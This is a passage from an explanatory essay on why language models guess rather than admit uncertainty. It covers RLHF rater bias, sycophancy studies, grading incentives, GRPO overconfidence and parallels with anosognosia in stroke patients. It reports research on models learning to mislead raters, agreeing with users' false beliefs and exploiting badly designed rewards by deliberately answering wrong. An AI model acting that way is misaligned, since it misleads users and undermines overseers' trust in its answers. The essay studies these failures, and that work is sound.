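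A model could also earn higher ratings by making its mistakes more convincing. Fein and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wen and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, as evidence of this danger. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, an authoritative tone made raters less likely to notice factual errors, which suggests one way this could happen. Training on those ratings would strengthen whatever wording had kept raters from noticing errors, even if the model did not represent the raters or intend to fool them.

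### Agreeing with the user

Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are false, tests in more detail how raters' preferences spread. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia report in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may find such answers more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake.

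Shapira and colleagues proved that training increases a behaviour when it is correlated with higher rewards among the answers the starting model already gives. With light training, the result depends on whether answers that agree with a false belief have a higher average reward than answers that correct it. With heavier training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can increase agreement even if agreeing answers have a lower average reward. The effect is small if the starting model almost always gives the same kind of answer, because training then has little variation to act on.

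Researchers tested whether reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 answers to each question that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On about 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

Shapira and colleagues then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the final answer more sycophantic on questions where the reward model gave agreement higher scores, and less sycophantic on the rest. Most questions were in the second group, which counts against the idea that optimising for human approval always makes models less honest. Even so, a version of the model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic overall than the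 version before that training.

Fein and colleagues found the same weakness on questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured it in 24 to 63% of cases. Subtracting a pattern of internal activity had worked for hedging, but it did not solve this problem. Whenever it reduced agreement with users who were wrong, it also reduced agreement with users who were right or caused other losses.

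Sycophancy can also make a model appear less confident than it should be, because a sycophantic model may retract a correct answer when a user doubts it. This complicates DeVilling's example of the time in Tokyo, in which the model truthfully admitted that it had no real-time data but may have done so because the user challenged it. The exchange does not show that the model had used this information about itself when it gave the time.

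### When people and rewards favour admitted doubt

People heed an AI's doubts when those doubts are reliable. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, another group of participants played 50 rounds of the trivia game and learned after each round whether they had been right to trust the AI. When the AI expressed certainty only about right answers and doubt only about wrong ones, it took participants about 20 rounds to reach the point where they relied on 99% of the certain answers and about 1% of the doubtful ones.

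For a third group, the AI expressed certainty about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. These participants made the right choice in only 86% of the later rounds, even though the AI's wording was reliable by then. Participants who had instead seen the AI express doubt about five right answers recovered fully, making the right choice in 98% of the later rounds. Overconfidence can thus harm an AI's users over time, but a rater who judges an answer once and never learns whether it was right cannot discover that harm.

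*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) also found that the value of a hedge depends on its accuracy. People accepted 59% of an AI partner's mistaken turns when it gave no warning, and 34% when the researchers placed a hedge on exactly those turns. Acceptance of correct turns barely changed. But when the hedges came from the AI's own uncertainty estimates, 13 of 42 fell on correct turns, and neither change in acceptance was statistically significant. Hedges may therefore help users only if the model's uncertainty estimates identify its mistakes reasonably well.

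Developers can tell annotators to reward answers that admit they might be wrong. Under the instructions in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), annotators judge whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness, and give credit to answers that make mistakes but say precisely where they might be wrong. This removes the reason to prefer a confident tone, but annotators still have to know which answers are correct. Hosking and colleagues caught errors that their paid workers had missed, which suggests that careful checking can help, although the researchers knew what they were looking for.

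Another approach is to score each answer with several reward models and lower its reward when the scores differ. Hahami and colleagues show how to do this within standard RLHF, but note that the models can share the same failings. This is a serious problem for hedging, because all five models that Fein and colleagues tested had the same bias and would often be wrong in the same way.

Removing the bias directly is more promising, but Fein and colleagues did not test whether training a language model with their corrected reward models makes it more honest about its limits. An unbiased reward model would also not affect training that uses known answers instead of human preferences. Such training usually gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer, as Mohamadi and colleagues point out.

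## Why does right-or-wrong grading make guessing pay?

Training can teach a model to guess even if nobody prefers a confident tone. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

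Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead a language model to make some false statements even if the training text contained none. They argue that later training fails to remove them because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

### Errors that begin in pretraining

Writing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the source of the training text and half are false ones picked at random. A language model can take the test if its probabilities serve as its verdicts. It counts as judging a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. They prove that

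error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ.

The error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and the misclassification rate is the share of the test it gets wrong. V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model produces statements above the cut-off with how often those statements occur in the source. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because miscalibration makes a model worse at predicting text.

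Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, and the model has to give a date. Because it has no evidence favoring any date, it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid. It is right about the false dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is one half. Since V/E is 1/364 and δ is 0, the bound implies an error rate of at least 99.7%. The actual rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

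A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large, because people seldom write that when stating a birthday.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model will lack using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts appear exactly once in the training text, many others probably do not appear at all. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts some allowances, which lowers the guaranteed minimum to about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model with 100 million training examples. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without questions or "I don't know" replies, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

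This fits the observation that models rarely get capital cities wrong, since capitals appear often in text. It does not explain every hallucination. Models have often invented book and article references, although most real references appear in several places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the argument, that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

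None of these errors requires a defect in self-knowledge. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates contains clear information that it has not learned the birthday. It produces a date anyway because a date is what usually comes next in its training text. Later training could in principle remove such errors, since a program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise returned "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Something else must explain why finished models still guess.

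### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and none by abstaining. Answering therefore has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. For example, a model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

Grading answers only as right or wrong can reward the less reliable model. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and didn't answer the other 63.2%. Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

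The researchers also tested whether scoring models by accuracy would discourage developers from adopting a simple safeguard. Four models answered each SimpleQA question twice, compared their two answers, and abstained if the answers disagreed. The table gives accuracy and a net score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, averaged per question. The researchers did not tell the models how they would be scored.

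| Model | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Net score without check | Net score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised its net score. Gemini 3 Pro's share of right answers fell by 10 percentage points, while its share of wrong answers fell by 19. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. The result is also further evidence that these models have usable information about their own reliability, since disagreement between a model's answers identified many of its errors.

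### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose to choose a threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" still earns 0. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. Multiplying by 1 − t shows that this is above zero when p − pt is greater than t − pt, which means when p is greater than t. The model therefore gains by answering only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

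With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. With an 80% chance it expects 0.2 points, so it should answer. The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds. The table shows the expected score from answering at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | 60% chance of being right | 95% chance of being right |
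|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0.5 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT once used them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym usually does less harm than a wrong guess about how much weight a lift can carry. A single model can adjust to a stated threshold and do well under every scoring rule, but if the test hides the threshold, a cautious model will do best under one rule and a bold model under another.

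### How popular benchmarks score abstention

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which counts a software repair only if it passes the tests, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to rate replies to real users out of 10. Under its instructions, an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" may score below a hallucination.

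The survey slightly overstates the problem. One of the nine, IFEval, tests whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, where abstaining makes little sense. The organisation behind one of the leaderboards runs tests on which "I don't know" is the right answer, but its main list doesn't include them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that such extra tests are not enough while the main scoreboards keep rewarding lucky guesses.

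Some laboratories have since changed how they judge their own models. Kalai and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score that adds 1 for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025, its published rules for model behaviour, ranks a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, but assigns no scores. The 2026 paper repeats the survey of ten benchmarks and names none that has changed its main score.

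Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks influence training indirectly, because developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores. That is plausible, but they did not measure it. Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its many abstentions lowered its accuracy, which suggests that accuracy scores don't always decide which models are released.

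### Rewards from automatic checks

Developers often use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to train a model on answers that a program can check. The model writes several replies to the same question, and the program scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. Training then makes replies with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

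Suppose a model writes four replies to a maths problem: one right answer, two wrong answers and one "I don't know". The right answer scores 1 and the others score 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each of the others. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. If wrong answers scored −1 instead, "I don't know" would get +0.30 and training would encourage it.

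If all four replies scored 0, none would be above or below average, and the model would learn nothing from the question. The scoring therefore discourages abstaining through questions the model sometimes gets right. It doesn't encourage abstaining on questions the model never gets right, and a habit of answering may carry over to them.

This incentive to guess does not depend on the rater preferences that can bias RLHF. Raters who dislike doubt can teach a model to stop hedging, but a program that checks only the final number gives "42" and "I'm not sure, but perhaps 42" the same reward.

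*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares reward schemes for models that give an answer and a confidence level. If the reward depends only on correctness, a wrong answer gets the same reward at 99% confidence as at 10%. Right-or-wrong grading can therefore explain why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it reports certainty. It also doesn't fully explain false reports by coding agents. If the reward depends only on whether the code passes its tests, claiming that the code works doesn't increase the reward.

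Even so, a guess without a hedge can mislead, because people tend to rely on plain statements.

### Overconfidence about random outcomes

GRPO can produce overconfidence even when the reward favours accurate probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of an event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so stating the true probability would maximise the average reward.

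The first experiment used a very simple model and 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own chance of a "yes". The model could predict any whole percentage from 1 to 99. After training with GRPO, it predicted 99% for every category with a true chance above one half and 1% for every category below it. Two other training methods, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated predictions.

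Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to predict whether altering a gene would strongly affect a cell. After GRPO, its calibration error was 29 percentage points, compared with 4 for the other methods. Its accuracy was about the same, because raising a prediction from 70% to 99% does not change which outcome is predicted.

The cause was GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a model makes two predictions, 80% and 99%. The 99% prediction scores 0.21 higher than the 80% prediction if the event happens and 3.00 lower if it does not. It scores 0.43 lower on average, so training should favour the 80% prediction.

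But GRPO rescales each pair of rewards by how far apart they are. The better prediction always gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether the gap was 0.21 or 3.00. The 99% prediction scores better 80% of the time, so its average rescaled reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and training favours it. In larger groups, the rescaled rewards are not simply +1 or −1, but the rescaling still shrinks the heavy penalty for being confidently wrong. When Bereket and Leskovec removed the rescaling, GRPO's predictions became well calibrated.

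These experiments are good evidence that a detail of the training method can cause overconfidence that nobody intended. They do not show that the same detail explains overconfidence about maths or code, because they rewarded predictions of random events, whereas most training on checked answers uses problems with a fixed solution and does not require a probability.

### Imitation and reward

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, give a more general reason to expect overconfidence from reward-based training. A model that learns by imitating examples does best when its probabilities match how often each answer occurs in those examples. Reward-based training instead keeps raising the probability of whichever answer scores better, so even a slight advantage in score can push a model towards near-certainty.

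They tested this by further training Qwen3-4B on seven sets of questions. One version learned to imitate correct answers, some of which the model had written itself. Another used GRPO, and a third used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They measured internal confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, or to "Yes" when they asked it whether its answer was correct.

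| Further training | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 16.3 | 0.81 |
| Imitation | 82% | 3.4 | 0.88 |
| GRPO | 81% | 13.5 | 0.81 |
| DPO | 81% | 11.7 | 0.79 |

Imitation greatly improved calibration and made the model's confidence better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. With more GRPO, calibration error fell slightly, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy, and AUROC barely changed. These results do not support the paper's statement that GRPO "degraded" the model's confidence. More GRPO did not fix the model's overconfidence, but the experiment cannot show whether GRPO caused it, because the model had already been through GRPO before the experiment began.

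Other studies disagree about whether GRPO makes confidence worse or just fails to improve it. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that GRPO gave models about 3% higher accuracy than imitation did, but most of their confidence stayed near 100%. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that confidence became steadily worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as GRPO raised accuracy. Both results support the more cautious conclusion that rewarding correctness alone does not teach a model to be less confident when it is likely to be wrong.

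### What a penalty needs in order to work

A penalty for errors works as intended only if the model can estimate its chance of being right reasonably well. Tan and colleagues point out that the threshold rule assumes this calibration. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3. If a model estimates a 90% chance of being right when the true chance is 60%, its estimate implies an average gain of 0.6 points per answer, but it actually loses an average of 0.6.

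Calibration alone is not enough either. Suppose a model will get 60 of 100 questions right but gives every answer a 60% chance of being right. Under the same penalty, it should abstain on all of them and score 0. A model that could identify its 60 right answers would give only those and score 60. A penalty can remove the reward for bluffing, but announcing it does not help a model recognise which of its answers are wrong. Training with penalties might, if the model's errors follow a pattern it can learn.

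Training can also only reinforce behaviour that the model sometimes tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that stated confidence stayed bunched around a few values even when the reward penalised miscalibration. If a model almost never states low confidence, training has few examples of it to reinforce. This limits what the model can learn from the reward, and the result could look like stubbornness even if the model has the relevant information.

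A badly designed reward can even favor wrong answers. Suppose a right answer with stated confidence c scores ln c and a wrong one scores ln(1 − c). A model with a 60% chance of being right then averages at best −0.67, but it could score −0.01 by deliberately answering wrong with 1% confidence. Tan and colleagues found that models do exploit such rewards on some questions. One scheme avoids this by giving a point for a right answer and subtracting the squared error of the stated confidence. The model then averages 0.36 if it tries to answer correctly and reports 60% confidence, and scores at most 0 if it deliberately answers wrong.

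Scoring every reply as right, wrong or "I don't know" also ignores how serious an error is and gives no credit for a useful hedge or a question back to the user. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be before it answers. A model that abstains correctly when a test states the penalty for a wrong answer may still have to infer how much harm a wrong answer would do in real use.

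## Do people judge themselves more accurately when accuracy is rewarded?

Penalizing a language model's wrong answers makes "I don't know" score better relative to a guess. Researchers can similarly increase the reward for accurate self-assessment, without changing people's impairments or the evidence for them, and see whether people judge themselves more accurately.

If people judge themselves more accurately when accuracy is rewarded, they must have had usable information about the impairment, or been able to get it by paying closer attention. If they don't improve, they may have no such information, as the deficit account holds, or a wish not to know may outweigh the reward. Another possibility is that the brain stored the information where it cannot influence the choice, as BM's answers after cold water in her ear suggest. A failure to improve is stronger evidence against a wish not to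 know when the reward is large, and a box of sweets is a small reward compared with the prospect of never using an arm again.

### A bigger prize for using both hands

*The Brain That Misplaced Its Body* (Shreeve, 1995) describes an experiment in which Ramachandran let three elderly patients with anosognosia, who denied that their left side was paralysed, choose between a one-handed task and a two-handed task. They could win a small box of candy or something similar for a one-handed task, such as stacking blocks or screwing a large nut onto a fixed bolt. They could win a much larger box for a two-handed task, such as tying a bow or cutting a circle out of paper. A patient who knew about the paralysis should have chosen the one-handed task, because they would fail the two-handed one and win nothing.

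Two other patients did that. They too had recently become paralysed on the left and showed signs of neglect, but they knew about the paralysis and were surprised that anyone would offer them the two-handed task. *Anosognosia in parietal lobe syndrome* reports that the anosognosic patients chose the two-handed task on 17 of 18 trials (Shreeve gives 15 of 16). They fumbled with the laces or scissors and either fell silent or blamed something like arthritis, but they chose a two-handed task again the next time. Ramachandran concluded that they had no tacit knowledge of their paralysis.

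The patients almost always chose tasks that would expose their paralysis, which is hard to explain under the defence account. A patient who knew about the paralysis at some level, and wanted to keep that knowledge out of mind, could have stacked the blocks, taken the small box and avoided the test.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that the patients had no information at all. It tested only three patients, and the prizes were trivial. One patient told Ramachandran, "I am diabetic, Doctor. I don't eat candy." The larger prize also made the two-handed task worth a gamble. Suppose a patient was certain he could win $2 with one hand, and could win $5 if he succeeded with two. He should try the two-handed task if he thought he had more than a 40% chance of managing it, so even a patient with serious doubts about his arm might choose it. Ramachandran could have looked for such doubts by raising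 the prize for the one-handed task until the patients switched.

The patients' failure to learn is also ambiguous. Shreeve writes that they did not seem to remember their failed attempts from one trial to the next, so each trial may have started from the same belief. One woman who had repeatedly failed to tie a shoelace later told a student she had done it, "with both hands". Ramachandran thought she would not have mentioned her hands unless she knew something was wrong with one of them. But he had just been asking her to choose between tasks for one hand and tasks for two, which would be enough to explain why she mentioned them.

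Ramachandran also tried something closer to making the truth less threatening. Scientific American's *Mind Over Body* reports a preliminary result in which he injected a patient with salt water and said it was an anaesthetic that would cause paralysis. The patient then admitted to being paralysed. The defence account would predict this, because paralysis should be easier to accept when its cause is temporary and harmless. But the injection also changed the evidence by giving the patient a new reason to expect paralysis.

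### Choosing the easier errand

In *Unawareness for motor impairment and distorted perception of task difficulty*, Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala developed Ramachandran's idea into the Errand Choice Test, which is designed for larger groups. Patients look at 16 pairs of drawings, each showing a one-handed and a two-handed task, and say which task would be easier for them in their current situation. They do not attempt the tasks or win prizes, and the test includes no question about whether an arm is weak.

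Many one-handed tasks are easier for everyone, so the researchers first gave the test to 65 healthy volunteers. The volunteers answered once as themselves and once imagining that they could not move one arm. For example, 53% thought rubbing their nose was easier than clapping, rising to 98% when they imagined the paralysis. Choosing the nose therefore scored 45 points, the difference between the two percentages. Pairs were worth less if imagining paralysis changed fewer answers, and the maximum total was 405. The researchers classed anyone who scored below 318 as unaware.

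Cocchini and colleagues tested 73 stroke patients with a weak or paralysed arm and could analyse the results of 71. Of these, 22 scored below 318. These 22 averaged 236, close to the 241 of healthy people with the use of both hands, while the other patients averaged 387. The researchers conclude that the unaware patients judged the tasks normally but did not take their own impairment into account. That is plausible, but the close match is less striking than it looks because the researchers selected these patients for their low scores.

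The same patients also took the picture test that Cocchini used in 2009, and 33 of the 71 overrated their ability at two-handed tasks compared with their caregivers' ratings. But 15 of those 33 chose errands much as someone aware of their weakness would. Different cut-offs may explain some of these cases, since the picture test counts mild unawareness and the errand test has a strict threshold. But only eight patients were mildly unaware on the picture test, so the cut-offs cannot explain all 15.

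These patients seem to have had some information about their weakness that affected their choices but not their ratings. A defence could cause this, because admitting that an arm does not work is more painful than saying that folding a sheet is harder than combing one's hair. But four other patients rated their abilities realistically and then chose errands as if they had two good hands. They had already admitted their weakness, so a defence does not explain why they didn't take it into account when choosing.

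The errand test probably revealed more hidden knowledge than Ramachandran's study did partly because the patients were different. He studied three people who flatly denied being paralysed, while Cocchini and colleagues tested patients with all degrees of weakness and awareness. Even so, many of their patients resembled his, since 18 of the 33 who overrated themselves also failed the errand test.

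The prizes may explain the rest. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 70% chance that his left hand will work. If the one-handed task pays $2 and the two-handed task pays $5, the two-handed task is worth $3.50 to him on average, so he should try it. If someone only asks him which task is easier, he should name the one-handed one. The same doubt would therefore show up in the errand test but not in Ramachandran's.

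### When overconfidence has a cost

In everyday life, a person who misjudges what an arm can do may drop something or fall. Researchers in Verona used such consequences in two studies. In the first, *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness* (2011), Moro, Pernigo and colleagues asked 12 anosognosic patients to pick up large objects, such as a saucepan and a tray with six glasses, and hold them level. Someone using both hands can hold such an object by its ends, but someone using one hand has to grasp it near the middle or it will tip.

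All 12 patients said they would use both hands, but five moved their good hand towards the middle of most objects. Two always took hold of the right-hand end, as if the left hand would take the other end, and the remaining five usually did the same, except with a long rod or umbrella. Neglect does not explain why patients grasped the end, because five patients who had neglect but knew they were paralysed reached for the middle or close to it.

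The five patients who reached towards the middle may have had knowledge of the paralysis that guided their right hand but not what they said. But each patient lifted every object four times, so some may instead have learned from a tilting tray where to put the right hand, without learning anything about the left.

In a separate task, the same patients tried five two-handed actions, such as clapping and dealing cards, and judged their ability before, during and after each attempt. Moro and colleagues found that three of them became more aware by trying. The count depends on an arbitrary cut-off: it included only the top quarter of the group, and a fourth patient missed it by a quarter of a point on a 15-point scale. None of the three was among the five who had reached towards the middle, and patients who did well on one task tended to do badly on the other. Patients apparently cannot easily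 put into words the knowledge that guides their hands.

In the second study, misjudging one's ability could be dangerous. In *Modulating anosognosia for hemiplegia*, D'Imperio, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2017) asked eight patients who were unaware of their paralysis and eight who were aware of it to rate, from 0 to 10, their ability to perform 20 actions that the paralysis made impossible. Half the actions were potentially dangerous, such as going downstairs or lighting a candle, and half were safe, such as sharpening a pencil. Patients gave ratings in an interview, just before trying each action, while trying it and after failing. Staff stopped them before they could hurt themselves.

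The anosognosic patients rated themselves more realistically during and after attempting an action than before it. Even before trying, they gave lower ratings for dangerous actions than for safe ones. A patient who has doubts about an arm or leg has good reason to act on those doubts when an action is dangerous, so the lower ratings could be the improvement that an incentive test looks for.

But the aware patients also gave lower ratings for dangerous actions. They already knew that they were paralysed, so danger cannot have made them aware of it. D'Imperio and colleagues acknowledge that patients may have said they could not do things because they wanted to avoid them, in which case their answers could be correct without reflecting awareness of the paralysis. Some of the dangerous actions may also have been harder, since the researchers paired walking, for example, with using a wheelchair.

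The full-body actions could help to separate fear from knowledge. Hammering a nail is risky for anyone, but standing up is dangerous mainly for someone who is paralysed, so a patient who believed that his leg worked should see little danger in it. The anosognosic patients were more realistic about full-body actions than about actions with the hands, while the aware patients did not show this difference. However, the anosognosic patients had practised full-body movements every day in rehabilitation, so they may instead have learned from failing at them.

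The improvement after trying is better evidence than the effect of danger, because only the anosognosic group improved. But a failed attempt gives a patient new evidence about the limb, so the improvement shows that some patients can use such evidence. It doesn't show that they had been hiding the impairment from themselves.

### Paying healthy people to be accurate

Researchers can run cleaner incentive tests on healthy people. In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning compared incompetence to anosognosia, because incompetent people do badly and fail to recognise it. *Skill and self-knowledge* cites their finding that people in the bottom quarter on a logic test did better than only about 12% of participants, but on average thought they had done better than 68%. Kruger and Dunning argued that judging an answer takes the same skill as producing it. This deficit account predicts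 that rewarding accuracy won't help.

Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Why the unskilled are unaware*, offered people incentives to estimate their own performance accurately. An early version of the work with the same title (Dunning, Banner and colleagues, 2006) reports five studies, some in real-world settings. Poor performers still lacked insight into their shortcomings when accuracy was rewarded.

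This is good evidence that poor performers were not just boasting. People who know they did badly and exaggerate to impress the researcher should give more honest estimates when accuracy is rewarded. But it does not prove that Kruger and Dunning were right about why poor performers overestimate themselves. The subtitle of *Skill and self-knowledge* describes the paper as an "empirical refutation" of their account. Part of the overestimation may also be statistical. The bottom quarter on any test includes some people who were unlucky that day, and they would overestimate their scores even if they knew their usual ability exactly.

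There is also evidence that motivation contributes to overestimation. *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It* (2015) found that poor performers overestimated themselves less when the task mattered less to their self-image. Lack of skill alone would not explain this, since people are no better at logic when it seems unimportant.

The two findings are compatible if the motive acts before the person gives an estimate. Someone who wants to be good at logic may notice the questions that went well and forget the ones that did not. By the time a researcher offers a reward, that person believes the flattering estimate and has no better one to report. Researchers can therefore use rewards for accuracy to detect lying, but may miss self-deception that is already complete.

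### Betting on oneself

Bets can also show whether people believe their own self-assessments. In *Do people really believe they are above average?*, Williams and Gilovich (2008) asked people to rate themselves on personality traits and then choose between two bets. They could bet that they had scored at least as high on a personality test as another randomly chosen participant, or bet on a random draw whose odds of winning matched their self-rating.

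For example, someone who claimed to rank above 70% of the others could bet on himself or on a draw with a 70% chance of winning. If he secretly thought he was average, he would expect to win only about half the time by betting on himself, so he should choose the draw. But people had no clear preference between the two bets, and a slight change in the odds of the draw made them switch. Williams and Gilovich conclude that people really believe their inflated self-ratings.

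The bets are evidence against strategic overestimation, in which people know the truth and say something else. But they do not show how people came to believe that they were above average, so here too a sincere belief may be motivated.

The same method would improve on Ramachandran's experiment. A doctor could ask a patient how likely he is to tie a shoelace successfully, then let him choose between betting on himself and entering a draw with the same chance of winning the same prize. If the patient said he was 90% sure but preferred a draw with a 50% chance, he would reveal a doubt he had not expressed. He would almost certainly believe what he said if he turned down even a draw with an 80% chance. Repeating the offer with a prize the patient cared about would show whether a larger reward could bring out doubts that a box of candy could not.

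## Do language models admit more when the payoff for admitting changes?

Researchers can change what a language model gains by admitting its limits, either by stating a new penalty or instruction in the prompt or by training the model further under a new reward. A prompt doesn't change the model itself, so if the model then abstains mainly on questions it would have got wrong, it must already have had usable information about which questions those were. Retraining does change the model, and each graded answer carries information about which questions it gets wrong. A retrained model that admits more may therefore be reporting what it could have reported before, or it may have learned something new about itself.

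A failure to improve is harder to interpret with prompts than with patients. The patients in Ramachandran's experiment went without a prize when they failed, whereas a model loses nothing when it ignores a penalty stated in a prompt. The penalty is in effect an instruction, which a model may follow poorly even if it has the information.

### Penalties stated in the prompt

Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on 1,319 school maths problems, 1,273 medical exam questions and 448 graduate-level science questions. Every prompt included "I don't know" as an option. One version of the prompt mentioned no penalty. In the other four, the researchers told the model to maximise its expected score, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a loss of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, depending on the version, for a wrong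 answer.

Under the threshold rule, a model facing a 100-point penalty should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. On the maths problems, the models almost never abstained, and their error rates stayed about the same however large the penalty. At that penalty, even a model that gets 96% of the problems right loses about 3 points per question by answering them all, whereas it would score zero by answering none. On the medical questions, the models were wrong 6% to 36% of the time but never chose "I don't know" in about 70,000 answers.

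On the science questions, which were harder, several models did abstain more when errors were penalized. GPT-4o abstained on 5% of them without a penalty and on 21% with a penalty of 100 points per error. DeepSeek-V3 went from 2% to 11%. These increases were much too small. No model got more than 74% of the science questions right without a penalty, so GPT-4o probably still got at least 5% wrong under the 100-point penalty, which would lose it an average of at least 5 points per question.

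As GPT-4o abstained more, it gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, which would have happened even if it had abstained at random. The difference between subjects is more informative. GPT-4o had the same "I don't know" option on the medical questions and never chose it, so it apparently became more cautious only when the questions were harder, which requires at least some information about difficulty.

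Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that the models answer out of ingrained habit rather than because they lack a capability. The flat results on maths and medicine do not establish this. A model that mistakenly puts its chance of being right at 99.5% on every question should answer them all, even when errors cost 100 points. To rule out such overconfidence, the researchers would also have needed to measure the models' internal confidence.

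One transcript does look like a habit overriding a decision. A maths problem said that two people's salaries had increased but didn't give the size of the second increase. DeepSeek-V3 noted the ambiguity and the 5-point penalty, called "I don't know" the safest reply and wrote it out. It then added "But if forced to choose", although nothing in the prompt forced it, and answered 99,076.92. The researchers count this as wrong, but it is the correct total if both salaries rose by 40%, so the model's doubts don't show that it made a mistake.

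A model can also wrongly abstain when it treats a question's wording as unclear. Facing a 25-point penalty, DeepSeek-R1 flagged a problem about kittens as possibly ambiguous and replied that it did not know, although the problem only required adding 7, 21 and 12.

Newer models may respond to penalties differently. Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini left most SimpleQA questions unanswered, so not all models have a strong tendency to answer.

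### Obstacles left out of reports

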